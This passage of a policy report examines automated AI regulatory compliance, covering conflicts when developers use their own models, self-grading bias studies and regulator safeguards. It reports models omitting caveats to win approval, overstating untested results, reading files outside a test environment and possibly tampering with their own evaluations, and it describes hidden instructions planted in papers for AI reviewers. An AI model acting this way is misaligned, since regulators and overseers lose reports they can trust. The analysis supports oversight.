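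The formula for comparing routes shows that cheaper paperwork saves a small firm a larger share of its filing cost. In the earlier example, paperwork made up only $0.3 million of the comparison filing's $40.3 million cost, so cutting it to $10,000 would save less than 1%. A small firm whose product would bring in $50,000 a month would lose $200,000 to the same four-month delay, so the filing would cost it $500,000 in all, and the same cut in paperwork would save 58% of that.

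Automation therefore matters to a large company mainly if it shortens the delay, and cheaper paperwork does little to make a lighter route less attractive. Small AI developers would also gain little from automation under today's frontier laws, which put their heavier duties on large companies. Automation would help small developers more if lawmakers extended those duties to them.

In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), the law professor Paul Ohm makes the bolder prediction that AI will make compliance so cheap that lawmakers can treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm reviewed the EU AI Act and concluded that AI could do all or part of every task the Act requires, from documenting a system's design to training staff. The prediction covers paperwork and the judgement behind it, but not the product changes a rule requires. Ohm also makes exceptions for rules that require people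 to deal with each other, such as review by a board, and for ambiguous rules. The term "substantially modified" in SB 53 is ambiguous because the law doesn't define it.

Ohm's claim that compliance is "now basically free" was premature in 2025 and still is. In November 2026 the best model passed barely a quarter of the tasks in Vals AI's strict test of legal work. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does. They also point out that even if compliance is going to become cheap, lawmakers still have to decide what to do until then.

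### Automatability triggers

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an automatability trigger, a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. Their sample bill would fine anyone who exports the parameters of certain dangerous models without permission. The bill covers models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and that would either raise a novice's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halve the cost of engineering one. Human experts now do much of the judging of whether a model would have either effect, and a small firm might not be able to afford them.

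The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system:

- can tell whether the bill covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each;
- is available to all affected firms on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- produces a summary that a person can easily review.

The figures are placeholders, but they show how demanding a trigger could be. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see no misses. Nobody has that many. The tool would also raise many false alarms, because dangerous models are rare. If five models in 1,000 were dangerous, a tool with 1% error rates would flag about 15, of which ten would be harmless. This makes the summary for human review an important part of the proposal.

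A compute threshold exempts small firms, whereas a trigger limits the cost for every firm that the rule covers. A trigger is also a compromise between people who fear regulating too early and people who fear regulating too late, because the law is passed in advance but takes effect only when the trigger is met.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the bargain fails if dangerous models arrive before cheap compliance tools. They also concede, in the Lawfare podcast *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the determination. The host, law professor Alan Rozenshtein, pointed out that governments have often told carmakers to cut emissions by a certain date and left them to find the technology. Frazier was open to a compromise in which the law takes effect after a fixed period, such as three years, even if no tool exists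 by then. This would also limit how long an unwilling official could stall.

Rozenshtein also asked why the technology industry would build tools that bring regulation into force. O'Keefe replied that outside firms could build them on existing models, including open ones, and that an agreement among developers not to build them would probably break antitrust law. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that a malicious developer could use the sample tool's scores, which measure how much a model helps with pathogens, to train a model to help more.

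### A presumption of compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators favour firms that use approved tools properly. A regulator might inspect such a firm less often, or presume that it complied unless someone shows otherwise. A statute could even treat proper use as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. A firm would lose this protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it into a favourable finding.

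Rozenshtein objected that companies might train their models to satisfy the tool while defeating the purpose of the rule. The objection rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Frazier answered that Goodhart's law applies only when there is a reward, and that automated compliance offers none, since the company carries on as before while AI does the paperwork. But the presumption of compliance is a valuable reward. O'Keefe conceded that AI systems might optimise against a measure more aggressively than people do, but added that regulators could use AI to spot weak measures while drafting a rule. The SocioHack experiments support O'Keefe's concession, since models asked only for a high score found loopholes by themselves.

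The exclusion for firms that mislead the tool covers only part of this problem. Suppose an approved tool wrongly passes a non-compliant model 1% of the time, and its errors are independent across submissions. A developer that submits 100 accurate but differently worded descriptions of the model has a 63% chance of at least one pass. Because none of the descriptions is misleading, the developer could claim the presumption unless the regulator counts repeated attempts as manipulation.

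### Three conflicts of interest

Any compliance tool could have these weaknesses, including one from an outside vendor. When a developer uses its own model, there are also conflicts of interest. The company gains from a less demanding route, the model may have learned to win approvals, and the model may be describing itself or its successor.

The bank studies, in which banks short of capital reported lower risk on the same loans, give the best evidence of how a company's interests affect its risk estimates. There is less evidence about AI developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR, which also saw non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion and had significant concerns about the report's analytical rigour.

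A weak argument is not necessarily biased, and Anthropic gave METR the extra material. In August the company also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a less flattering rating. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not.

Suppose a company trains a model to write submissions and gives it one point for each one the regulator accepts. The regulator accepts 70% of submissions that include an honest caveat about a test and 90% of those that omit it. Training will favour omitting the caveat, even if every remaining sentence is true. If the regulator later discovers 5% of the omissions, the company would have to deduct more than four points for each discovery for the honest version to score better on average.

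There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has trained a model on regulators' decisions, but instructions alone can have a similar effect to such training. In the tax experiments, models changed their reading of a rule to suit the client. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a related weakness. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it had recognised as false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low. The examples include the claim that the moon landing was faked, which is very different from a false statement in a safety report.

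Another finding in the card is closer to compliance work. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, mostly on an early version of the model, and found some cases where the model appeared to treat a caveat as important but left it out of its answer. In another case, the model reported that a computer-game strategy "wins decisively" in test runs it had never carried out. These cases don't show how common the behaviour is, because Anthropic looked mostly at transcripts its monitoring had already flagged. In its broader tests, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models.

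Researchers have studied this conflict by asking language models to grade their own work. A model that gives itself high marks may be biased, or its work may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier studies for mixing up these two explanations.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using tasks that a program could mark. Twelve models wrote answers to instructions such as "no commas" and to coding problems, then judged whether their own and other models' answers met each requirement. The researchers looked only at requirements that an answer had failed and calculated

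**self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes**

A ratio of 1 means no bias, however lenient the judge is overall. On the coding problems, most judges scored significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.78 and GPT-5 scored about 20. GPT-5's ratio looks worse than it is, because it judged 97% of the requirements correctly, and the ratio can be very high when mistakes about other models are rare. On the simpler instructions, the bias was statistically significant for only two judges. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

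Hiding the author's name may do little to stop a model from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers without knowing who had written them, and every judge placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing the judges the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. By contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when authorship was hidden. Their models judged sets of story requirements picked from a shared list, not pieces of writing. When the researchers added labels, the judges raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

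The two results are consistent if a judge favours its own style as well as its own name. A safety report has a recognisable style, which the story requirements lacked. In that case, a developer that removed the model's name from a draft would address only one source of bias.

The bias can also extend to related models, which matters when a model assesses its successor. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other studies that found favouritism towards models from the same family and models that behave similarly.

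Anthropic tests whether its models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour more leniently when told that Claude, rather than another company's model, produced them. Mythos 5.1 was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards Claude, but the difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, which would rarely change a verdict. The test can't detect a preference for Claude's style. All of these experiments measure grading, and a model may behave better or worse when it describes its own dangers to a regulator.

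### How developers have used their own models

Developers have used AI in safety work for some time. O'Keefe and Frazier note that some frontier developers use AI to attack models as part of their safety testing, and cite OpenAI research from January 2025. Ohm cites reports from the same year that Meta would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, but does not say which model would do the work.

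The most detailed examples come from Anthropic. The company disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure its abilities. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

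*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a LessWrong post, objects that Anthropic admitted the circularity without resolving it. The objection is fair about the tests, since a model that had tampered with them could also have hidden the evidence. Anthropic's other reason, that its usual training was unlikely to produce such goals, doesn't depend on the tests.

Anthropic has also used models to review what it publishes. In April, it had Claude Mythos Preview review the draft section on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) in the system card for Opus 4.7. According to Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, the review noted that staff had prepared the assessment under "real time pressure" and with less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models.

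Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the draft of the September card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave it access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft contained material misrepresentations or left out important concerns. It called the draft "accurate and unusually candid" but listed several omissions. For example, the card reported an incident in which the model read files outside its test environment, but described only in general terms two similar observations that Anthropic's staff had internally grouped with it. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe those two, and that neither was as concerning as the incident it had reported.

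This is close to regulatory work. SB 53 lets a developer put its transparency report in a system card, and Anthropic's card refers to its compliance framework for California and the EU. The reviewer could compare the draft with internal records and was not the model under assessment, both of which strengthened the review. But the reviewer was an earlier model from the same family, and Anthropic wrote its instructions and published the result. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar point about Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, arguing that when most evaluators come from one family, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

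Anthropic has also used a model on a problem with its own controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had used Claude with the bioweapon filters and their logging switched off. For its August risk report, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review what the contractors had written. The model was mainly judging people, so it had less opportunity to favour itself, but Anthropic still had an interest in a reassuring answer.

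None of these examples shows a model choosing a lighter regulatory route for its developer, and no such case appears to be public. The examples involve testing, review and record searches, not legal questions such as whether an updated model counts as "substantially modified". Most also come from one company's voluntary disclosures, so they reveal little about other developers. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none exists, because developers can keep such decisions and any use of AI in them private.

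### Lawyers, consultants and models

In-house lawyers and paid consultants, like the company that pays them, have an interest in a lighter regulatory route. A consultant who advertises a high approval rate also has a reason to present the facts favourably. But lawyers and consultants rarely have to assess dangers they pose themselves, and they face personal consequences that a model does not.

A lawyer who helps a client commit fraud can lose their licence and face prosecution. Professional rules in most American states usually require a company lawyer who knows of a violation likely to cause the company substantial harm to report it to more senior people, and if necessary to the board. Many consultants don't need a licence, but clients can sue them for careless advice, and prosecutors can charge them if they knowingly help deceive a regulator. But a company lawyer works for the company,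 not the public, and may properly argue for the lightest route the law allows.

A model has no licence or savings to lose. If its memo is wrong, any liability falls on the company and perhaps on the people who approved the memo. The company can discard an unwelcome answer and ask again in a new session, which is harder to do with a general counsel who remembers the first answer. A lawyer or safety engineer who disagrees can resign or refuse to sign, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. If AI replaces most of the people who do this work, fewer employees will know enough to object.

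## Safeguards in the rules and at the regulator

If AI does most of a company's compliance work and few employees know enough to object, regulators will have to catch more bad decisions themselves. Tax authorities and bank supervisors have already tried several of the tools this would require.

### Checking that every regulator gets the same facts

Frontier developers usually answer to several regulators at once and rarely drop one, so a limit on switching regulators, like the one for troubled American banks, would do little. Regulators could compare what a developer has told each of them. The three state laws cover many of the same subjects, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) points out, so a developer's submissions under them should overlap substantially.

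Each version of a model would need one identifier that the developer uses everywhere. Regulators could then keep a shared table of each version's training compute, release date, reference model, main test scores and incidents, and use software to flag any differences. Suppose a developer tells the EU's AI Office that an update materially increased its model's hacking ability, but publishes no new report in California. Both positions may be defensible, because the two sets of rules use different tests, but the mismatch would give officials a reason to ask about it.

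EU tax authorities run a much larger exchange, which the European Commission's *evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) examines. They put some records, such as tax rulings with cross-border effects, in a central directory that every member state can search. The whole system costs the authorities about €42 million a year. In several of the exchanges, they can't match 5% to 15% of the data to a taxpayer, and resolving those cases by hand is expensive. Matching should be far easier in frontier AI because there are perhaps a dozen large developers.

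Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. Under the EU Code, the AI Office is to protect what signatories send it, and California accepts confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The regulators would need an agreement before they could exchange such material, and a developer that feared leaks might write vaguer reports. The comparison also won't reveal a wrong figure if the developer gives the same one to every regulator.

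### Fixed baselines and shorter chains

When companies compare each product with the one before, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the rules allow a difference of one risk point in any comparison, and a developer fully assesses one model and then releases 11 more, each one point above the last. Every release would be within the limit, but the final one would be 11 points above the assessed model. A regulator can limit the number of successive comparisons or require every comparison to be with a fully assessed model.

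| Rule | Full assessments needed | Largest gap from a fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous model, no limit | 1 | 11 points |
| Compare with the previous model, at most three links | 3 | 3 points |
| Compare with the last fully assessed model | 6 | 1 point |

The fixed baseline gives the most protection and requires the most work. If the models barely changed, though, it would require no more full assessments than an unlimited chain, while the three-link rule would still require three. The fixed baseline therefore concentrates assessments where the risk is rising, which makes it the better choice for frontier AI. The EU Code arguably requires it already.

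A developer with several fully assessed models could still pick whichever baseline made the new model look safest. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the baseline itself, or by requiring the most recent fully assessed model of the same family. But a new model can match any baseline on every benchmark and still have a dangerous new ability that none of them measures.

### Adding up changes and sampling the decisions not to file

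A cumulative test for updates should measure change from the last version the developer reported, as FDA's test for devices does, and it should combine different kinds of change. Suppose a model's success rate on cyberattack tasks and the share of harmful requests it answers each rise by 30%. If the threshold for each is 50%, neither change triggers a report. But successful attacks per harmful request have risen by 69%, because the two increases multiply.

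A better rule would require a report once the product of the two figures has risen by half since the last report. In the earlier example of five updates in a year, the developer would report in July and September. It would have to run the same tests on every update and, whenever it changed the tests, run the new ones on the old version too. Random error would sometimes trigger an unnecessary report.

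The regulator also needs to see some of the decisions not to file. It could require a short memo for every update and request the memos for a random sample of updates within weeks of release, while the facts are fresh. It should draw the sample from the developer's release log, since a sample drawn from the memos would miss any update without one. For updates made under a change plan it approved in advance, the regulator would only need to check that they passed the agreed tests.

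Frontier AI developers make few enough decisions for this to work. Ten developers with monthly updates would make 120 decisions a year. If 12 were wrong and the regulator reviewed 24 at random, it would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, and would find 2.4 on average. It would then have a rough estimate of the error rate, which nobody has for FDA's letters to file.

Random review is much weaker against a company that knowingly skips a filing. Suppose the regulator reviews a share *p* of decisions, and whenever it finds a bad one it makes the company stop selling the product and file. The company then bears the cost it tried to avoid, but only with probability *p*. Skipping the filing stops paying only if

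**penalty ≥ cost avoided × (1 − p) ÷ p**

In the earlier cost table, the comparison filing cost $40.3 million, nearly all of it from delay, which a company would save by avoiding that filing. To offset that saving, the penalty would have to be about $363 million if regulators reviewed 10% of filings, $121 million at 25%, and about $40 million at 50%. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Sampling without larger penalties would therefore mostly help honest companies correct their mistakes.

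### Retesting and common test portfolios

Bank supervisors can compare banks' risk models without knowing the true level of risk. They give every bank the same list of borrowers or trades, called a common test portfolio, and each bank runs its own model on it. Any difference in the results must come from the models or the people using them. In 2013 the Basel Committee published such a comparison for 32 large banks. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. For the most extreme banks, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. The European Banking Authority now runs such a comparison every year.

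An output floor limits how low a bank's total risk-weighted assets can go, while a test portfolio shows which banks' estimates are unusual. A regulator could use a set of open-weight models as a test portfolio for AI developers. Each developer would test the models with its own procedure and report how dangerous it rated each one. If four developers rated a model above their threshold for cyberattacks and a fifth rated it well below, the regulator would ask the fifth how it had tested the model.

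AI has an advantage over banking here because the regulator can build test cases with known answers. For example, it could train a model to hide its hacking skill unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, then see whose procedure finds the skill. Banks can't be sure of a borrower's true chance of default even after the loan is repaid.

However, developers would know this was an examination and might test the portfolio more carefully than their own products. The open models would also be weaker than the newest closed ones, so a procedure that worked well on the open models could fail on the closed ones. Banks that see they are outliers may also move towards the average, even when their own estimate was better.

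For these reasons a regulator also needs some independent retesting of the product. Outside evaluators would run tests the developer had not seen, both on the version it released and on a version without safeguards. This is the most expensive of the four remedies, because it takes skilled people, computing power and access to the model, but it's also the only one that can show directly that a reported score is too low. A developer that can pick its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one, so the regulator should choose the evaluator, or rotate evaluators as American examiners rotate at state banks.

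### Making companies disclose their schemes

All four remedies depend on the regulator knowing where to look. Tax authorities have tried to solve this problem by requiring people to report avoidance schemes. The UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes rules (DOTAS), which took effect in 2004, apply mainly to promoters, the firms that design and sell the schemes. A promoter must explain a scheme to the tax authority, HMRC, within five days of first marketing it, according to *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*. The rules define reportable schemes by "hallmarks", many of which involve a hypothetical question, such as whether a promoter could charge a premium fee. Users of a scheme put its reference number on their tax returns.

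DOTAS worked well as an early warning. By 2012 promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes and HMRC had initiated 93 changes to tax law, according to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012). Tax practitioners said the large accountancy firms had become less active in the market. But promoters had still disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, many of them variations designed to get around the latest change in the law. The models in the SocioHack experiments responded in much the same way when researchers patched the loopholes they had found.

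Enforcement was weak. From September 2007 HMRC opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to disclose, and in most cases it concluded that the promoter had complied. It applied 11 penalties of £5,000 each, or £55,000 in total, while it estimated that the schemes it was investigating put £10.2 billion of tax at risk. A promoter with a legal opinion that a scheme didn't need disclosure could claim a "reasonable excuse" and pay nothing. AI advisers would make that defence even more damaging, because a company could get an opinion in minutes and keep asking until it got the one it wanted.

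Disclosures of tax avoidance schemes fell from 587 in 2004–05 to 77 in the year to September 2013, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013). The law firm credited a tougher HMRC, but the fall could also mean that promoters had stopped reporting. HMRC had never estimated how many schemes went undisclosed. Later evidence supports the second explanation, at least for the worst promoters. In *Criminalising tax avoidance* (2025), the tax lawyer Dan Neidle wrote that all the schemes his organisation had investigated should have been disclosed, and none had been. Those schemes are not a random sample, since investigators look for bad cases. TaxWatch wrote in *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) that HMRC would probably never collect a £1 million penalty it had charged one promoter.

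The EU's version, DAC6, covers cross-border arrangements, and authorities began exchanging reports in 2020. Its drafters made some hallmarks broad so that no harmful arrangement would escape reporting. The European Commission found that, as a result, member states interpret them differently and companies report both too much and too little. Much of the information arrives as free text that is hard to analyse, and the form doesn't require companies to identify the non-EU countries involved.

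The Commission's figures give little support for DAC6 itself. The Commission estimates that the whole system of tax cooperation brings in about €6.8 billion a year. Exchanges about income and bank accounts account for €1.2 billion and reports by multinationals for the other €5.6 billion, which leaves nothing for DAC6. Its true benefit is probably above zero, since deterrence and better laws are hard to count.

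In June 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the scheme back. The proposal would exempt about 3,000 multinational groups that already pay a global minimum tax, saving about €300 million a year, according to Arthur Cox's *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation* (2026). That saving is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own evaluation, which puts businesses' costs for everything outside bank-account reporting at about €54 million a year. The proposal would also drop the generic hallmarks and limit reporting to arrangements that companies have begun to carry out, according to Grant Thornton's *DAC Recast*. Companies would no longer have to report ideas they never act on, but authorities would get less early warning.

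A disclosure rule for frontier AI should therefore use a few narrow hallmarks that depend on facts a developer can look up. For example, it could require a developer to report:

- a training run that ends less than 10% below a legal threshold;
- a comparison with any model other than the most recent one to have had a full assessment;
- a change to a test or threshold that lowers the rating of a model awaiting release.

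None of these is wrong in itself, and the developer could explain its reasons in a paragraph. A vendor whose compliance tool recommends the same arrangement to many clients resembles a promoter, so one report from the vendor could cover them all. The rule would not cover routes outside the hallmarks. It would also need a meaningful penalty for failing to report, and relying on an opinion from its own AI should not excuse a company.

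### Rules that look to purpose

Any list of routes will miss some. In tax law, many countries deal with this through a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that follows the wording of the law but has little purpose except to avoid tax. The UK's National Audit Office lists the signs of avoidance that HMRC, the UK tax authority, looks for, such as transactions that have no economic substance, have no commercial reason or involve contrived steps.

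The same approach would work for the developer that splits one upgrade into monthly four-point pieces. Officials would ask whether its engineers would have released the upgrade that way without the ten-point threshold. Emails and release plans from before the decision would usually be better evidence than a memo written afterwards.

Courts can do part of this work without a special rule. In 1936 British judges held that people could arrange their affairs to minimise tax. From 1981 they looked at a series of transactions as a whole, and later asked whether Parliament meant a provision to cover what had really happened. Between April 2010 and November 2012, HMRC won 51 of 60 judgments on avoidance schemes. But this approach has limits when the wording is clear. In 2011 the taxpayers won in *Mayes*, although one judge wrote that Parliament could not possibly have intended the benefits they received.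 The cases were also slow, and HMRC had 41,000 of them open.

The UK added a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. It applies only if nobody could reasonably regard a tax arrangement as a reasonable course of action, and HMRC must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying it. The rule's effect is hard to judge, because annual scheme disclosures had already fallen to 121 before it took effect, and Neidle was still finding hopeless schemes on sale in 2025.

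The EU Code's clause on interpretation is weaker than a rule of this kind. Samwald and colleagues put it in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides how the commitments are read. The recital calls purposive interpretation "particularly important" because AI develops so quickly, and says that doubts about which risks count should be resolved by considering the probability and severity of harm. This could settle what a word such as "material" means, but it doesn't give the AI Office a separate power to cancel the benefit of a contrived route, and it can't easily extend a measure to a case the measure plainly doesn't cover. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a developer that exploits a gap in the Code may still be in breach of the Act.

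Purposive rules give companies less legal certainty. A developer that follows the text may learn two years later that a regulator reads the purpose differently. A developer that fears this may file unnecessary reports or hold back an update that would have made the model safer. DAC6 shows how a broad test can produce extra paperwork and uneven enforcement. Small companies suffer most because they can't afford a dispute with a regulator.

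Lawmakers can reduce this drawback by setting a high standard, like the British one, that confines the rule to extreme cases, and by giving companies some protection if they disclose what they did. In the United States, a taxpayer whose transaction lacks economic substance generally faces a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they didn't disclose the relevant facts. An AI law could likewise reserve its heaviest penalties for developers that chose an aggressive reading and didn't disclose it. Combining disclosure with a purposive rule seems better than using either alone, since the regulator learns about the route from the disclosure and can act on it under the rule.

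### AI at the regulator

Regulators will want AI to help them read the additional memos, samples and disclosures. FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa in June 2025. The following month, CNN reported that employees had found that it made up studies and misrepresented real research. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. Employees also said it couldn't answer simple questions about a company's filing history because it lacked access to many of the documents. Those reports are well over a year old, and models have improved, but a made-up study in a safety review can do harm even if it's rare.

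Searching old filings for contradictions is a safer use, provided the tool returns passages and not conclusions. The tool would extract each factual claim into a table, with the model's name, the test, the score and the number of attempts, then look for claims that can't both be true. An official could compare the two passages side by side in minutes. Suppose the tool compares 5,000 pairs of claims, of which 20 conflict. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 68 flags, 18 of them real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 11 hours. Many real conflicts will have innocent explanations, such as a test that the developer has since revised.

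An AI regulator's best tool may come from a company it supervises. The experiments on models that grade their own work suggest that the regulator should at least review each submission with a model from a developer other than the one that submitted it. It should also run the search on its own computers, so that the tool's supplier can't see which filings interest the regulator.

Companies will adapt to automated reviewers. If a developer can guess which model the regulator uses, it can run its draft through that model and revise until the model flags no more problems. Some of this revision is useful because it fills real gaps, but it can also teach the developer which phrases make a weak argument acceptable to the model. Some researchers have gone further by hiding instructions in their papers that tell AI reviewers to be positive. In July 2025, Nikkei found 17 such preprints, some with the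 instructions in white text or tiny print.

Regulators can defend against hidden text by giving their AI only what a person would see on the page. It is harder to stop companies from wording submissions to suit the AI, but a regulator can change models and instructions without notice and have people read a random sample of the submissions the AI didn't flag. If those readers find many more problems than the AI did, companies may have learned how to get past it. The best protection is to rely less on prose and more on tests that outside evaluators rerun, because rewriting a memo doesn't change the test results.

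### Testing a rule before adopting it

Regulators can also use AI before a rule exists. Liu and colleagues suggest running loophole-finding models on a draft so that lawmakers see the gaps before companies do. California could try this with a definition of "substantially modified" by giving several models the draft, the costs of delay and an instruction to release updates as cheaply as possible. If many of the models' plans split upgrades into small pieces, the drafters could add a cumulative test and run the models again on the new version.

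A model trained to find loopholes might be cheap to reuse on new rules. In the SocioHack experiments, a model trained only on real historical rules scored more than 15 percentage points higher on unfamiliar invented rules than a model trained directly on those invented rules. About 13% of the distinct plans for the historical rules matched no known amendment. Some of these may be new loopholes and others may be wrong, so Liu and colleagues want experts in the field to check every proposal before anyone acts on it. The experts' time would probably be the main expense of using such a model.

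The exercise can make a rule worse if drafters add a clause for every plan. The many amendments to the EU's tax cooperation law since 2011 have made it harder to use, according to the Commission. Drafters should first look for a single change that blocks the mechanism several plans rely on. They should also keep the remaining plans private until the rule is settled, because companies could exploit any loopholes that haven't been fixed.

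### What California can check now

California has few people to do any of this. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both descriptions are fair, because the attorney general can investigate a company and demand its records, but nobody has the job of routinely testing whether its reports are true.

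The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office would use the money to set up channels for receiving incident reports and confidential risk summaries. The Department of Justice would get eight positions and $2.2 million, bringing the total to about $2.8 million a year. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a dedicated commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars.

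| What a developer claims | What the state can do with its present powers and staff |
|---|---|
| It has published the required documents | Read them and check the contents |
| An update was not "substantially modified" | Compare it with the public framework, or open an investigation |
| Its test results are accurate | Look for contradictions, but not routinely rerun the tests |
| It has reported every critical safety incident | Follow up tips, press reports and incidents the public submits |

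If ten developers each sent a summary every three months, the Office of Emergency Services would receive 40 a year, which two people could read carefully. They could also run the search for contradictions if the office could use AI on confidential material. The law would have to change for the office to review no-filing memos, since developers don't have to write them. The office would need far more money or outside help to retest models.

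An earlier version of SB 53 would have provided some of that help. In July 2025 the bill required yearly independent audits from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025), but the legislature later dropped the audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for auditors and for "independent verification organizations", but neither requires developers to use them (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). An audit under one of the laws can count in a developer's favour in a later lawsuit, but it doesn't settle the case.

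California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations. It also raised the question of whether the state should require independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether verifiers should work inside the laboratories. The recommendations the governor released in November go further, calling for baseline standards set by the state and independent testing throughout training, development and release. These measures would address two large gaps, since the state now has no routine way to rerun developers' tests and lets developers set their own thresholds.

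These are still proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to treat them as urgent. Without such a vote, a verification law passed in 2027 would begin in January 2028, the same month as the Illinois audits.

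## Safeguards inside the company and in the AI tool

Any new California verification law is at least a year away, but a developer can change how its own model handles filing questions now. A hypothetical filing illustrates one way to do this.

### One update, from question to signature

A large developer published a transparency report on version 4.0 of its model in March. It has since released versions 4.1 and 4.2 without reports, and it plans to release version 4.3 in October. Its framework treats a version as substantially modified if, since the last version with a report, the model's score on a cyberattack test has risen by ten percentage points or the share of harmful requests it answers has doubled.

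The compliance team gives the company's model the March report, every change since March, the test results, the framework and the text of SB 53. The instructions leave out the release date and the company's preferred answer. They tell the model to list any missing facts before giving a conclusion.

| | 4.0 (reported in March) | 4.2 (on sale now) | 4.3 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tasks completed, out of 400 | 31% | 36% | 39% |
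| Harmful requests answered | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Longest unattended run open to customers | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 hours |

The model then lists the possible routes, including bad ones, and gives a reason for keeping or rejecting each.

| Route | New report? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 4.3 with 4.2 | No, up 3 points | Reject: the framework requires a comparison with 4.0 |
| Call the release a research preview | No | Reject: 40,000 customers would use it for ordinary work, so evaluation isn't its main purpose |
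| Release the new training now and the longer runs next month | No | Reject: the engineers have no technical reason to separate them |
| Raise the framework's threshold to 15 points | No | Reject: this release is the only reason for the change |
| Compare 4.3 with 4.0 | No, up 8 points | Keep: this follows the framework |
| Publish a report | Yes | Keep: this would take four days |

The model's answer uses the comparison with 4.0, which requires no report. It is also instructed to give the evidence against that answer. With 400 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the eight-point rise is about 6.6 points, so the true rise could be more than ten points. If the attack test is a fair guide, 100 harmful requests would now lead to 2.3 completed attacks instead of 1.2, although neither figure has crossed its threshold.

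A second model, made by another company, receives the same file with instructions to argue for a report. It finds that the attack test stops every attempt after 30 minutes, while customers will be able to run 4.3 for three hours. The team repeats the test with a three-hour limit, and 4.3 completes 45% of the tasks. Customers of 4.0 never had more than 30 minutes, so its score of 31% remains valid. The increase is 14 points, so the framework requires a report.

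The company's head of safety compliance reads a two-page summary of both arguments, decides to publish and signs the decision. The release slips by four days. Longer unattended runs also change what the model's environment allows it to do, so the company sends the EU's AI Office an updated report with the same figures.

### The same question, asked for the lightest route

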